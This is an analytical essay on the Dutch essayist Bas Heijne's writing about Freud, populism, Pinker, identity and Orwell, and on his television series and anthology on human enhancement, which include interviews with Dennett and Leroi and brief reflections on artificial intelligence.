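Heijne admits that the attack is a somewhat arbitrary symbol. Conrad had already portrayed the terrorist's urge to destroy in *The Secret Agent* (1907), and Heijne considers both Islamist and far-right terrorism new forms of an old phenomenon. He says the only surprise was that people had stopped expecting terrorism.

### Freud and the price of civilisation

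The title comes from the Dutch translation of Sigmund Freud's *Das Unbehagen in der Kultur* (1930), known in English as *Civilization and Its Discontents*. In Heijne's epigraph, Freud writes that man has a huge amount of inborn aggression and is tempted to exploit, humiliate, torture and kill his neighbour. Freud rejects the idea that man is a gentle creature who needs love and fights only in self-defence.

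If this is true, people can live together only by restraining themselves. Laws enforce some of this restraint. According to Freud, people also learn to turn their aggression against themselves as conscience, and they feel it as guilt. They become safer but lose some of their happiness. No reform can completely remove this unease, because it comes from the same restraint that makes society possible. Freud also observed that love can bind a large group together as long as there are outsiders left to hate.

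The last point makes Heijne's 2011 argument much darker, since the community that people long for may need an enemy. Before Heijne, the French philosopher Régis Debray had recommended *Das Unbehagen* in Le Monde as an explanation of riots in the French suburbs, according to *Zonder hulpconstructies gaat het niet*. Debray pointed out that Freud, though he thought religion a neurosis, credited it with uniting isolated individuals by channelling their aggression. If Freud was right, a society in which religion fades needs something else to do this.

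Heijne also borrows Freud's earlier distinction between the pleasure principle, the urge to have what we want at once, and the reality principle, the ability to postpone or give up a wish when circumstances don't allow it. According to the bookseller Hamelyn's description of the 2016 edition, *Onbehagen* examines whether a culture that puts instant individual satisfaction first has lost its sense of reality. Heijne told Trouw in 2017 that the great lie of the time was to pretend that people can always get what they want, and that they become angry when they are refused.

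In Freud's book, civilised people suffer because they have to restrain themselves, whereas in Heijne's account people today suffer because nobody prepared them for that restraint. Both explanations may be true of the same person, but they suggest different advice.

In a public conversation in The Hague on 29 November 2016, three weeks after Donald Trump's election, Heijne and the philosopher Gabriël van den Brink disagreed about how much people still suppress their drives. Van den Brink, who had published a book about political discontent in 1996, thought they no longer do, and gave the example of travellers who push everyone aside to catch a train, according to Stichting Beroepseer's *Verslag bijeenkomst Twintig jaar Nederlands onbehagen*. Heijne thought people still suppress quite a lot. He said the protests against centres for asylum seekers had been uncivilised, but nobody had died or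 been seriously injured.

Heijne was less calm about the politicians. Wilders had called on people to resist and handed out cans of "resistance spray", but later said that resistance must stay within the law. In Heijne's view, Wilders kept to the rules himself while giving others permission to break them.

### Pinker's figures

Steven Pinker, a Canadian-American psychologist, is the best-known opponent of this kind of pessimism. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) he uses falling numbers of war deaths, among other figures, to argue that people are becoming more peaceful. Heijne sets out the optimists' case at some length. They argue that crime has been falling for years in many Western countries, that hunger and disease are declining, and that violence shocks us more because we see less of it. In their view, a few attacks and a few authoritarian governments are blips, and any one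 person's chance of dying in an attack is tiny.

Heijne grants that there is plenty to discuss in books like Pinker's, but he treats them as "a barometer for our time" (translated). He argues that such writers are trying to offer an antidote to growing pessimism, and that nobody would need one if people still took progress for granted.

He is probably right about the mood. Prospect's 2018 review of Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, *Steven Pinker's new book is a compelling manifesto for optimism*, first lists reasons to despair, from fundamentalism to a shortage of clean water, and then turns to the good news. But the barometer reply doesn't answer Pinker's objection. It explains why someone would write such a book in 2011 or 2018, but the figures in it could still be correct.

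The same kind of reply works against Heijne. Prospect's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2020), a review of a hopeful book by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, suggests that intellectuals follow the rule "dark is deep" and began to ridicule Pinker when he became cheerful. Optimists may write to comfort people and pessimists to look profound, but these motives are not evidence of whether violence has declined.

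Heijne has a better answer in his account of his youth. He had expected nationalism and religious fanaticism to die out, and a fall in war deaths doesn't show that they have. He could also say that Freud never predicted constant bloodshed, since restraint works most of the time, and that a century of restraint can end quickly. But if Freud's thesis is consistent with both falling and rising violence, no figures could count against it. Heijne's remark that nobody died in the asylum protests is also somewhat similar to Pinker's argument.

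Boeddhistisch Dagblad's *Optipessimist* compares Pinker with Heijne's book and the four-part television series of the same name, and concludes that each man chose the signals that suited him. It describes humans as brilliant bunglers and attributes the disagreement to Pinker seeing the brilliance and Heijne the bungling. This is a little unfair to Pinker. Long series of death rates are better evidence of a trend than a single terrible event, and Pinker also discusses violent impulses at length in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, where he calls them our inner demons. He believes that institutions, trade and reason can keep them in check. He and Heijne disagree mainly about how far we can trust those checks to last.

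### Remedies

Heijne attributed the populist vote to resentment, because people feel looked down on and populists promise them complete control over their lives. In The Hague, Van den Brink made a harder objection to this. He said that many voters have had bad experiences with a particular group, have thought about their vote and deserve to have it taken seriously. Heijne answered that Dutch people from immigrant families were becoming afraid too, and that everyone was withdrawing into their own group. This may be true, but it doesn't answer Van den Brink, and it suggests that Heijne, in looking for the longing behind a complaint, can easily forget to ask whether the complaint is justified.

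The two also differed over what to do. Van den Brink wanted people to get better at tolerating opinions they dislike, and thought that teachers, police officers and other public professionals could do much good just by doing their jobs well. Heijne said that trust mattered most, because groups that don't trust each other fall back on identity instead of working together. He blamed politicians for giving up on community and said that something had to take its place. But he was very gloomy, and knew of few cases in history in which emotions had run so high and things had ended well.

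Heynders asks whether Heijne offers a solution to populism. She finds a kind of answer in the childhood memory that closes the 2011 essay. In her reading, it places him between progressive politicians and populists, and between reason and emotion, and lets him doubt both abstract ideas and practical plans. That is a fair description of an essayist's freedom. Heijne isn't a minister, and a good diagnosis is useful by itself because a bad one leads to bad policy. But he also says that something must fill the emptiness, so readers can reasonably ask what. A divided society lacks trust, and calling trust the key doesn't tell anyone how to get it.

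*Staat van Nederland* (2017) is subtitled "a plea", and its title can mean either the state or the condition of the Netherlands. As early as 2001, Heijne had written that the loss of faith had left a spiritual no man's land, because the Dutch had put no deeper idea of their country in its place. In 2017, Les plats pays summed up his position as a plea for community. In this view, a government can't create community with measurable targets, statistics and efficiency. People need a shared story, and if the elite won't tell it, Heijne will make a modest start himself.

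This is more definite than trust, and it explains why he dislikes politicians who follow the opinion polls. It also raises Freud's problem again, because anyone who tells a national story has to decide who belongs in it, and the people left out are the obvious targets of everyone else's aggression.

Heijne took up the subject again in the 2018 Jan Terlouw Lecture, which he gave with Kiza Magendane. De Graaf and Jensen's *Veilig* (2019), the next lecture in the series, lists its title as *Broederschap* ("Brotherhood"). Also in 2018, Heijne collected shorter pieces on Dutch manners and politics in *Hoe Hollands wil je het hebben?* ("How Dutch Do You Want It?"). The first piece starts from the national statistics office's finding that almost a quarter of people on long-term sick leave said a colleague had threatened, bitten or otherwise mistreated them. The second part of the book is titled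 "You Are Not the People" (translated).

### *Mens/Onmens*

Heijne's *Mens/Onmens* (2020) ("Human/Inhuman") begins in Paris again, on the evening of 15 April 2019, as Notre-Dame burned. People around him softly sang the Hail Mary, and he briefly felt an emotion that was new to him. By midnight, his phone was full of tweets about a tired civilisation. For hours after the Charlie Hebdo attack, he had faced something without a meaning, but this time people were offering meanings before the fire was out. A young French acquaintance who had wept at the pictures soon suspected that somebody had planned the fire. In Trouw, the Dutch priest and writer Antoine Bodar called it a symbol of a humanity that had declared God superfluous.

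President Macron wanted an "inventive reconstruction", but the French Senate insisted that the cathedral look exactly as it had before the fire. Heijne comments that the senators cared more about who the French had been than about who they are or would like to be. He sees two obsessions of the age in this dispute, truth and identity, and his new argument is that they are closely connected.

Heijne doesn't think that liars in power are enough to explain "post-truth" politics. One of his examples is Frans Klein, a director of the Dutch public broadcaster, who in 2018 defended cuts to journalistic programmes. Klein said that the drama series *House of Cards* had introduced far more people to political scheming than a news programme ever could. Another example is a badly paid restaurant worker in Paris, who agreed that fake news was a good subject and then said that you can find the truth only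 outside the official media.

The American critic Michiko Kakutani blames relativism, which she says spread from left-wing universities to the populist right. Heijne agrees that the right eagerly uses relativist arguments, but he looks for a deeper cause. He thinks quarrels about facts are often about who gets seen and who has power. The restaurant worker's case fits this explanation, though he may also just have been wrong about the newspapers.

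Heijne is harsher about identity here than in 2011. According to *Da gade gij nie bepalen*, Guido Deraeck's review in the Flemish journal Oikos, he describes identity as a closed circuit that makes meaningful relationships outside the group almost impossible. Deraeck uses the book mainly to criticise the right-wing Flemish government of the time and presents the book as a contest between the Enlightenment and its enemies. This makes Heijne sound closer to Sternhell than he was nine years earlier, when he insisted that everyone has both sides in them.

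Heijne answers the question of what to do most clearly near the end of the book. In 2015 the German chancellor Angela Merkel said "Wir schaffen das" ("We can manage this") about the arrival of hundreds of thousands of refugees. Critics called her naive. Heijne argues that a person can know that the task is enormous, that success is far from certain and that it will require sacrifices, "and then do it anyway" (translated). This also answers the question that troubled him in *Onbehagen*. A person can hold a dark view of human nature and still act on Enlightenment ideals, as long as they don't need a guarantee that those ideals will prevail. In the book's epigraph, Albert Camus similarly asks how to live without believing in either God or reason.

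This answer is attractive and more practical than a shared story, because a government can carry it out. But Heijne's 2011 essay contains the best argument against it. In that essay he blamed progressives for pursuing fine ideals while ordinary people felt abandoned. Similarly, many Germans felt that nobody had asked them. The far-right Alternative for Germany entered the federal parliament two years after Merkel's remark.

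### *Beeldenstorm* and the essay on Orwell

Heijne's next essay, *Beeldenstorm*, is named after the sixteenth-century iconoclasm in which Protestants in the Low Countries smashed images in Catholic churches. According to the publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Hoeksteen Boekhandel, it is about #MeToo, Black Lives Matter and the coronavirus pandemic, and whether they herald a humanist revolution or a time of chaos. Heijne's earlier books had dealt mostly with people who thought that equality had gone too far, whereas supporters of #MeToo and Black Lives Matter complained that it had never arrived, so an argument about populist resentment could not simply cover them as well. The same page includes a recommendation from the optimist Bregman, who calls Heijne one of the sharpest thinkers of our time.

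In *Hoe we allemaal nationalist zijn geworden* ("How We All Became Nationalists"), Heijne writes about people who feel sure that others are at fault. He wrote it to accompany a Dutch translation of George Orwell's "Notes on Nationalism" in *Over nationalisme* (2023). Orwell used "nationalism" for any loyalty that puts a group beyond criticism, whether a nation, a church or a political movement. By this definition, a cosmopolitan progressive can also be a nationalist.

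Heijne starts with an absurd case from Russia, where Orwell's *1984* climbed the bestseller lists after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, declared that the novel was really about the end of liberalism. Heijne also criticises Orwell's Western admirers, who use him as "a wet rag" (translated) to slap their opponents with, but seldom to examine their own thinking. Orwell was harder on himself, admitting in "Shooting an Elephant" that as a policeman in Burma he had killed the animal to avoid losing face in front of a crowd. In his essay on the corruption of English, he told readers they would find in it the faults he was attacking.

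## Technology, human enhancement and artificial intelligence

In his writing on technology, Heijne again asks what holds people together. One chapter of *Moeten wij van elkaar houden?*, his 2011 essay on populism, is about the internet and is titled "One World? Or: a World of One's Own?" (translated).

In Heynders's summary, Heijne saw two opposite beliefs spreading at the same time. One was "wikinomics", the belief that people all over the world can produce knowledge together, as Wikipedia's volunteers do. The other was the belief that only personal experience counts. He connected this second belief with talent shows such as *Idols*, and with a culture that had once admired the artist as a genius and now admired celebrities. People who hold the first belief welcome the impersonal, while those who hold the second reject any authority outside themselves. Heijne related both to what he considered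 the two dogmas of the time: that no story binds everyone any longer, and that each individual builds a world of his own.

This describes *Idols* better than it does Wikipedia, whose editors have to agree on a single text and support it with published sources. They still depend on experts and on a common account of the facts. Both probably reflect a suspicion of gatekeepers, since viewers of *Idols* could overrule the jury and anyone can correct Wikipedia. As a critic, Heijne had good reason to notice this.

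### Icarus and the disenchanted world

By 2014 Heijne had also written an essay on Icarus, the boy in the Greek myth who flies too close to the sun on wings of feathers and wax. The essay is about the conflict between the human urges to put the world in rational order and to be enchanted by it. Heijne writes that the sixteenth-century painter Pieter Bruegel, known for a *Fall of Icarus*, could still take a natural order for granted.

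To explain what has changed since then, Heijne turns to "the disenchantment of the world", a phrase of the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber meant that modern people are sure they could find out how the world around them works, because they no longer believe that mysterious forces are involved. They do not necessarily know more about it than people did before. His example was the tram, which most passengers ride without any idea of how it works. Weber foresaw that such people would stop respecting limits set by nature. In Heijne's view, they can only read the myth of Icarus as a technical failure, in which Icarus used the wrong material and should choose a better one next time.

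Heijne goes further than Weber, because people now explain themselves scientifically as well. His main example is Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher who argued that blind natural selection produced the human mind out of purely mechanical parts. Dennett kept meeting people who feared that such a world has no room for deeper meaning, and so none for morality. Heijne thinks they have a point, because if the world has no meaning of its own, everything that is possible seems to be allowed.

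Heijne does not want to bring the old enchantment back, though. He believes that everything people use to give life meaning comes down to brain activity, but says that knowing this doesn't stop that activity. He tells of a neuroscientist who had her genome mapped and felt a bond with her ancestors, and even with all of humanity, when she saw the results. Science gave her the facts, but she needed feeling and imagination to give them meaning. Heijne warns that people who lose this ability will have only calculation left.

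It is a good example of how science can feed the imagination, but it doesn't remove the fear that everything is allowed. A feeling of kinship with humanity may well make someone behave better, but it gives people who don't have that feeling no reason to hold back.

### Dennett and Leroi

Dennett had given Heijne his answer to this fear some years earlier, in an interview at Tufts University near Boston. They probably spoke around 2006, since they discuss Dennett's book on religion from that year. Heijne (2015) used the interview to introduce *Kleine filosofie van de volmaakte mens* ("A Little Philosophy of the Perfect Human"), an anthology on human enhancement, the use of technology to improve healthy people's bodies, minds or offspring.

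Dennett says in the interview that people are afraid science will take away their free will. He thinks free will has grown. The cells in a human body are like tiny robots and have no freedom, but together they form a creature that can think about its future and act on what it foresees. He defines freedom as the ability to avoid things, which is easier in a world with fixed laws, where people can predict what will happen, than in a world ruled by chance. People who can cure a disease are therefore freer than their ancestors. Dennett compares those who feel belittled by this to an audience that resents having a conjuring trick explained.

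Heijne presses Dennett on what people will do with so much freedom. He asks whether we want that freedom if we can soon put a chip in our children's heads to improve their results at school. Dennett replies that the fear of artificial things is strange. By his definition, a skyscraper is as natural as a beaver's dam. People already queue for new hips and hearts, and he is convinced that one day they will queue for artificial brains. He says another material could in principle do the work of any part of the brain, so it is only a matter of time.

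This doesn't answer Heijne's question of whether we should want the chip. Being told that skyscrapers are natural doesn't help a parent who has to decide.

The step from replacing hips to replacing brains is also larger than Dennett makes it look. People get a new hip because the old one hurts, and afterwards they can judge whether the new one is better. With an artificial brain, it is uncertain whether the person who wakes up is still the patient. This does not worry Dennett, because he thinks a part that does the same work is as good as the original, but the comparison with hip operations will not reassure anyone who doubts that.

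Heijne recalls that he needed time to get used to the idea and wondered whether Dennett was right. But he never asked himself whether he would want a computer in his own head, because he couldn't imagine it. Until then he had read about such techniques without much attention, as material for wild thought experiments.

Heijne found it harder to stay detached from the subject when he later interviewed the evolutionary biologist Armand Marie Leroi for NRC. Leroi told him that ethical debates about enhancement were pointless, because if people really want something and science makes it possible, it will happen, whatever ethicists think. He granted that ethicists are right that new technology raises important questions, "but they never give the answers" (translated). Heijne found this funny and true, but he grew uncomfortable when Leroi mentioned that fewer and fewer children with Down's syndrome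 are born, because parents choose abortion. Heijne felt that he ought to have an opinion about this, but didn't know what it should be.

Leroi's example understandably troubled Heijne more than Dennett's. Parents were already making decisions about Down's syndrome, while nobody could buy an artificial brain. Heijne began to suspect that his idea of a human being had become outdated, like the pointed roof children still draw on a house.

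### *De volmaakte mens*

Heijne explored these questions in *De volmaakte mens*, a six-part television series that VPRO made with the humanist broadcaster HUMAN. VPRO describes it as a personal quest to find out what being human means in an increasingly technological society, for which Heijne interviewed philosophers, technologists and scientists around the world. The accompanying anthology, with a foreword dated May 2015, collects work by thinkers who flatly contradict each other.

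The first episode is about designer babies, children whose parents have chosen some of their traits, according to VPRO's pages of viewers' reactions. Heijne asks in the foreword what he would think of picking his own children's looks, intelligence and character. He also wonders whether people will want to see a partner's genome before agreeing to have children.

Two thinkers in his anthology give opposite answers. The Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu believes that people have a moral duty to have the best children they can, even if this takes genetic modification. The American political philosopher Michael Sandel thinks we should see life as something given to us and should not want absolute power over it. This may not persuade readers who don't believe that anyone gave us life, but Sandel makes another argument in *The Case against Perfection* (2007) that doesn't depend on that idea.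 He argues that successful people have a reason to share with others as long as they know they owe their talents to luck. If their parents had chosen those talents, they might well think they owed nobody anything.

Heijne raises a similar worry when he asks what will happen to a society in which some people can afford enhancement and others can't. Savulescu could reply that rich parents already buy their children better schooling, and that a government could pay for everyone's treatment. Public funding would deal with unequal access, but not with Sandel's point about luck.

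The second episode is about death. It probably included VPRO and HUMAN's item *Preventief onderhoud aan je lichaam* ("Preventive Maintenance on Your Body"), which features the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey. De Grey regards ageing as damage that the body accumulates from birth. He argues that if doctors repair the damage in time, a person of eighty-eight could have the body of a twenty-five-year-old, and people could live to 150 or perhaps even 1,000.

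The last figure has some basis. People who never aged would still die in accidents or from infections, and if their risk of dying stayed at one in a thousand every year, they would live for a thousand years on average. De Grey's argument therefore depends on whether medicine can repair all the damage, which nobody had done in a human being when Heijne met him.

Heijne wonders whether he would want to live forever, and whether such a life would become aimless or boring. These are good objections to a life that can't end, but de Grey's patients could still die and could refuse further treatment. Heijne's question about who can afford improvement is harder for de Grey to answer, because a rich person who lived for centuries could keep money and power throughout.

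The third episode, on tinkering with the soul, is about the mind. One viewer asked in response, "who am I if I don't make my own choice?" (translated). Heijne had asked a similar question of Dennett, whom he suspected of taking it all too lightly, when he raised the possibility of a drug that would make another person fall in love with you.

Dennett answered that he didn't underestimate such problems, but that they were ethical, not metaphysical. He meant that people can allow one thing and forbid another without first deciding what is natural. He thought their rules should at least be consistent, but weren't. Athletes may not take anabolic steroids, yet they may train at high altitude and follow bizarre diets for the same purpose. Nobody bothers a musician who takes beta blockers to calm his nerves before an audition. Dennett thought most of these rules were products of history and that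 setting new ones was a matter for politics.

He is right that we don't need metaphysics to object to the love drug, because drugging people without their consent is wrong whatever the drug does. The chip in the schoolchild's head is a harder case, because parents make decisions for their children all the time and the child might later be grateful.

The fourth episode deals with the bionic human, whose body is partly machine. One viewer concluded that the technology was advancing faster than people think, and Heijne had the same impression. He writes that computing, nanotechnology, neuroscience and biotechnology are converging, and that much of what he had thought was far off was already possible or soon would be. He asks whether he would fall hopelessly behind if he chose not to be enhanced, and whether others would then shut him out.

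This is one of his best questions, because it reveals a weakness in Leroi's argument. Leroi assumes that a technology spreads because people want it, but an implant could also spread because everybody else at work has one. Many people would then pay for an implant they would rather do without, and they might all have preferred a rule against it.

One viewer found that the fifth episode, "Human versus Machine" (translated), suddenly made tinkering with human DNA seem old-fashioned. In the foreword, Heijne asks whether artificial intelligence will be a way out for a humanity that can't solve its great problems, or whether it is life-threatening, but he doesn't choose. The hopeful answer depends on the assumption that people fail to solve these problems because they aren't clever enough. This is true of some problems, such as an incurable disease, but others persist because people want different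 things, and a more intelligent adviser wouldn't necessarily change that.

Dennett thought technology that nobody understands was a more realistic concern than the robot as a monster. He told Heijne about a conference on robots in England that, to his surprise, British Telecom had sponsored. The company's telephone network had become so complicated that no person or team of specialists understood it. It wanted to know whether somebody could develop a robot that was human enough to talk to people and computer enough to understand the network. Dennett compared the company to riders on a gigantic elephant who can only hope that it won't step into a ravine. The proposed remedy had a flaw, though, because people who didn't understand the network couldn't easily check what the robot told them about it.

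Dennett had the same fear about the internet, which people keep supplied with power "like a kind of slaves" (translated) although they can't fully understand or control it. He still thought its benefits outweighed its harms, but he noticed that the line between reliable and unreliable news was fading. He said his opponents had no need to censor his book on religion when they could bury it under false rumours. Heijne remarks that Dennett sounded sincerely worried for the first time in the conversation, which surprised him because Dennett specialised in calming people's fears of technology. About five years later, Heijne's own chapter on the internet dealt with the loss of a common story rather than the loss of common facts that had worried Dennett.

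Heijne's question about AI dates from May 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT made chatbots popular, so it doesn't show what he thinks of them. Brief web and news searches found no statements by him about chatbots or AI companies from 2022 to 2026, though his later books, interviews and lectures may contain some.

The last episode is about what a human being is. According to Heijne, Immanuel Kant considered this the only question philosophy has to answer. Heijne himself had always found it challenging but without consequences for his own life. The anthology's two extremes are Max More and John Gray. More, a transhumanist, wants people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits and thinks it is our task to take over from Mother Nature. Gray, a British philosopher, replies that humans can't improve humanity because they are all too human themselves. Heijne must have found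 this objection familiar, a year before *Onbehagen*.

Gray's objection is strong against anyone who expects technology to make people good. It is weaker against de Grey, who only wants to make them healthy, because human failings have not stopped people from inventing vaccines.

### Society and the market

Heijne writes in the foreword that science can't determine how far people should go and that society has to decide, and he complains that society hardly discusses it. He asks whether we should just shrug, as Leroi seems to do, and leave these decisions to the market like everything else. He clearly thinks we shouldn't. He admits that he still has no answers but sees no reason to stop asking.

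Leroi's prediction is too sweeping to justify resignation. The Dutch Embryo Act forbids parents to choose a child's sex except to avoid a serious hereditary disease, although some parents would like to. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes, and a year later a court sent him to prison. The rules didn't stop him, which supports Leroi in one respect, but scientists around the world condemned the experiment and clinics did not rush to copy it. A rule that people sometimes break can still slow a technology down, which gives others time to find out whether it is safe.

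It is less clear that "society" and "the market" are the real alternatives. The example that first disturbed Heijne fits neither. A national screening programme, which needs a government licence, offers Dutch women prenatal tests, and each woman then decides for herself. Nobody decided that there should be fewer people with Down's syndrome. If society were to decide, it would have to tell pregnant women which reasons for an abortion are good enough, and Heijne doesn't suggest that it should.

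The history of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, is another reason for caution. Heijne mentions it in connection with the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, whose lecture "Rules for the Human Park" caused an uproar around 1999. Sloterdijk argued that people could no longer avoid the consequences of technologies for improving themselves, and he spoke of "breeding" humans, which reminded Germans of the Nazis. Heijne dates the present debate from that lecture. But the eugenicists of the twentieth century relied on governments rather than the market. Governments forcibly sterilised people in democracies such as Sweden and the United States as well as in Nazi Germany, and many respectable citizens approved. Heijne needs to explain what would keep a society from deciding badly again.

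Leroi's joke about ethicists also applies to Heijne, who asks many questions in his four-page foreword and answers none of them. That is defensible in an anthology meant to start an argument. Yet he ends the foreword with the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who said in the series that people can no longer appeal to a moral authority outside themselves. Heijne concludes that we have to give the answers ourselves.

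Dennett had proposed finding them through open debate, in which people would revise their values where necessary. He suspected that the results would be rather banal, much like a grandmother's advice not to hurt anyone, but expected more trouble over how much we owe to others. At the time, Heijne doubted whether a rational debate could ever settle people's deepest convictions, and Dennett said that they would only find out by trying. By 2015 Heijne was asking for such a debate himself. He didn't say what should happen if it failed to produce agreement, which is likely if Savulescu and Sandel both take part, and a parliament that has to vote on a law about choosing embryos can't wait until they agree.
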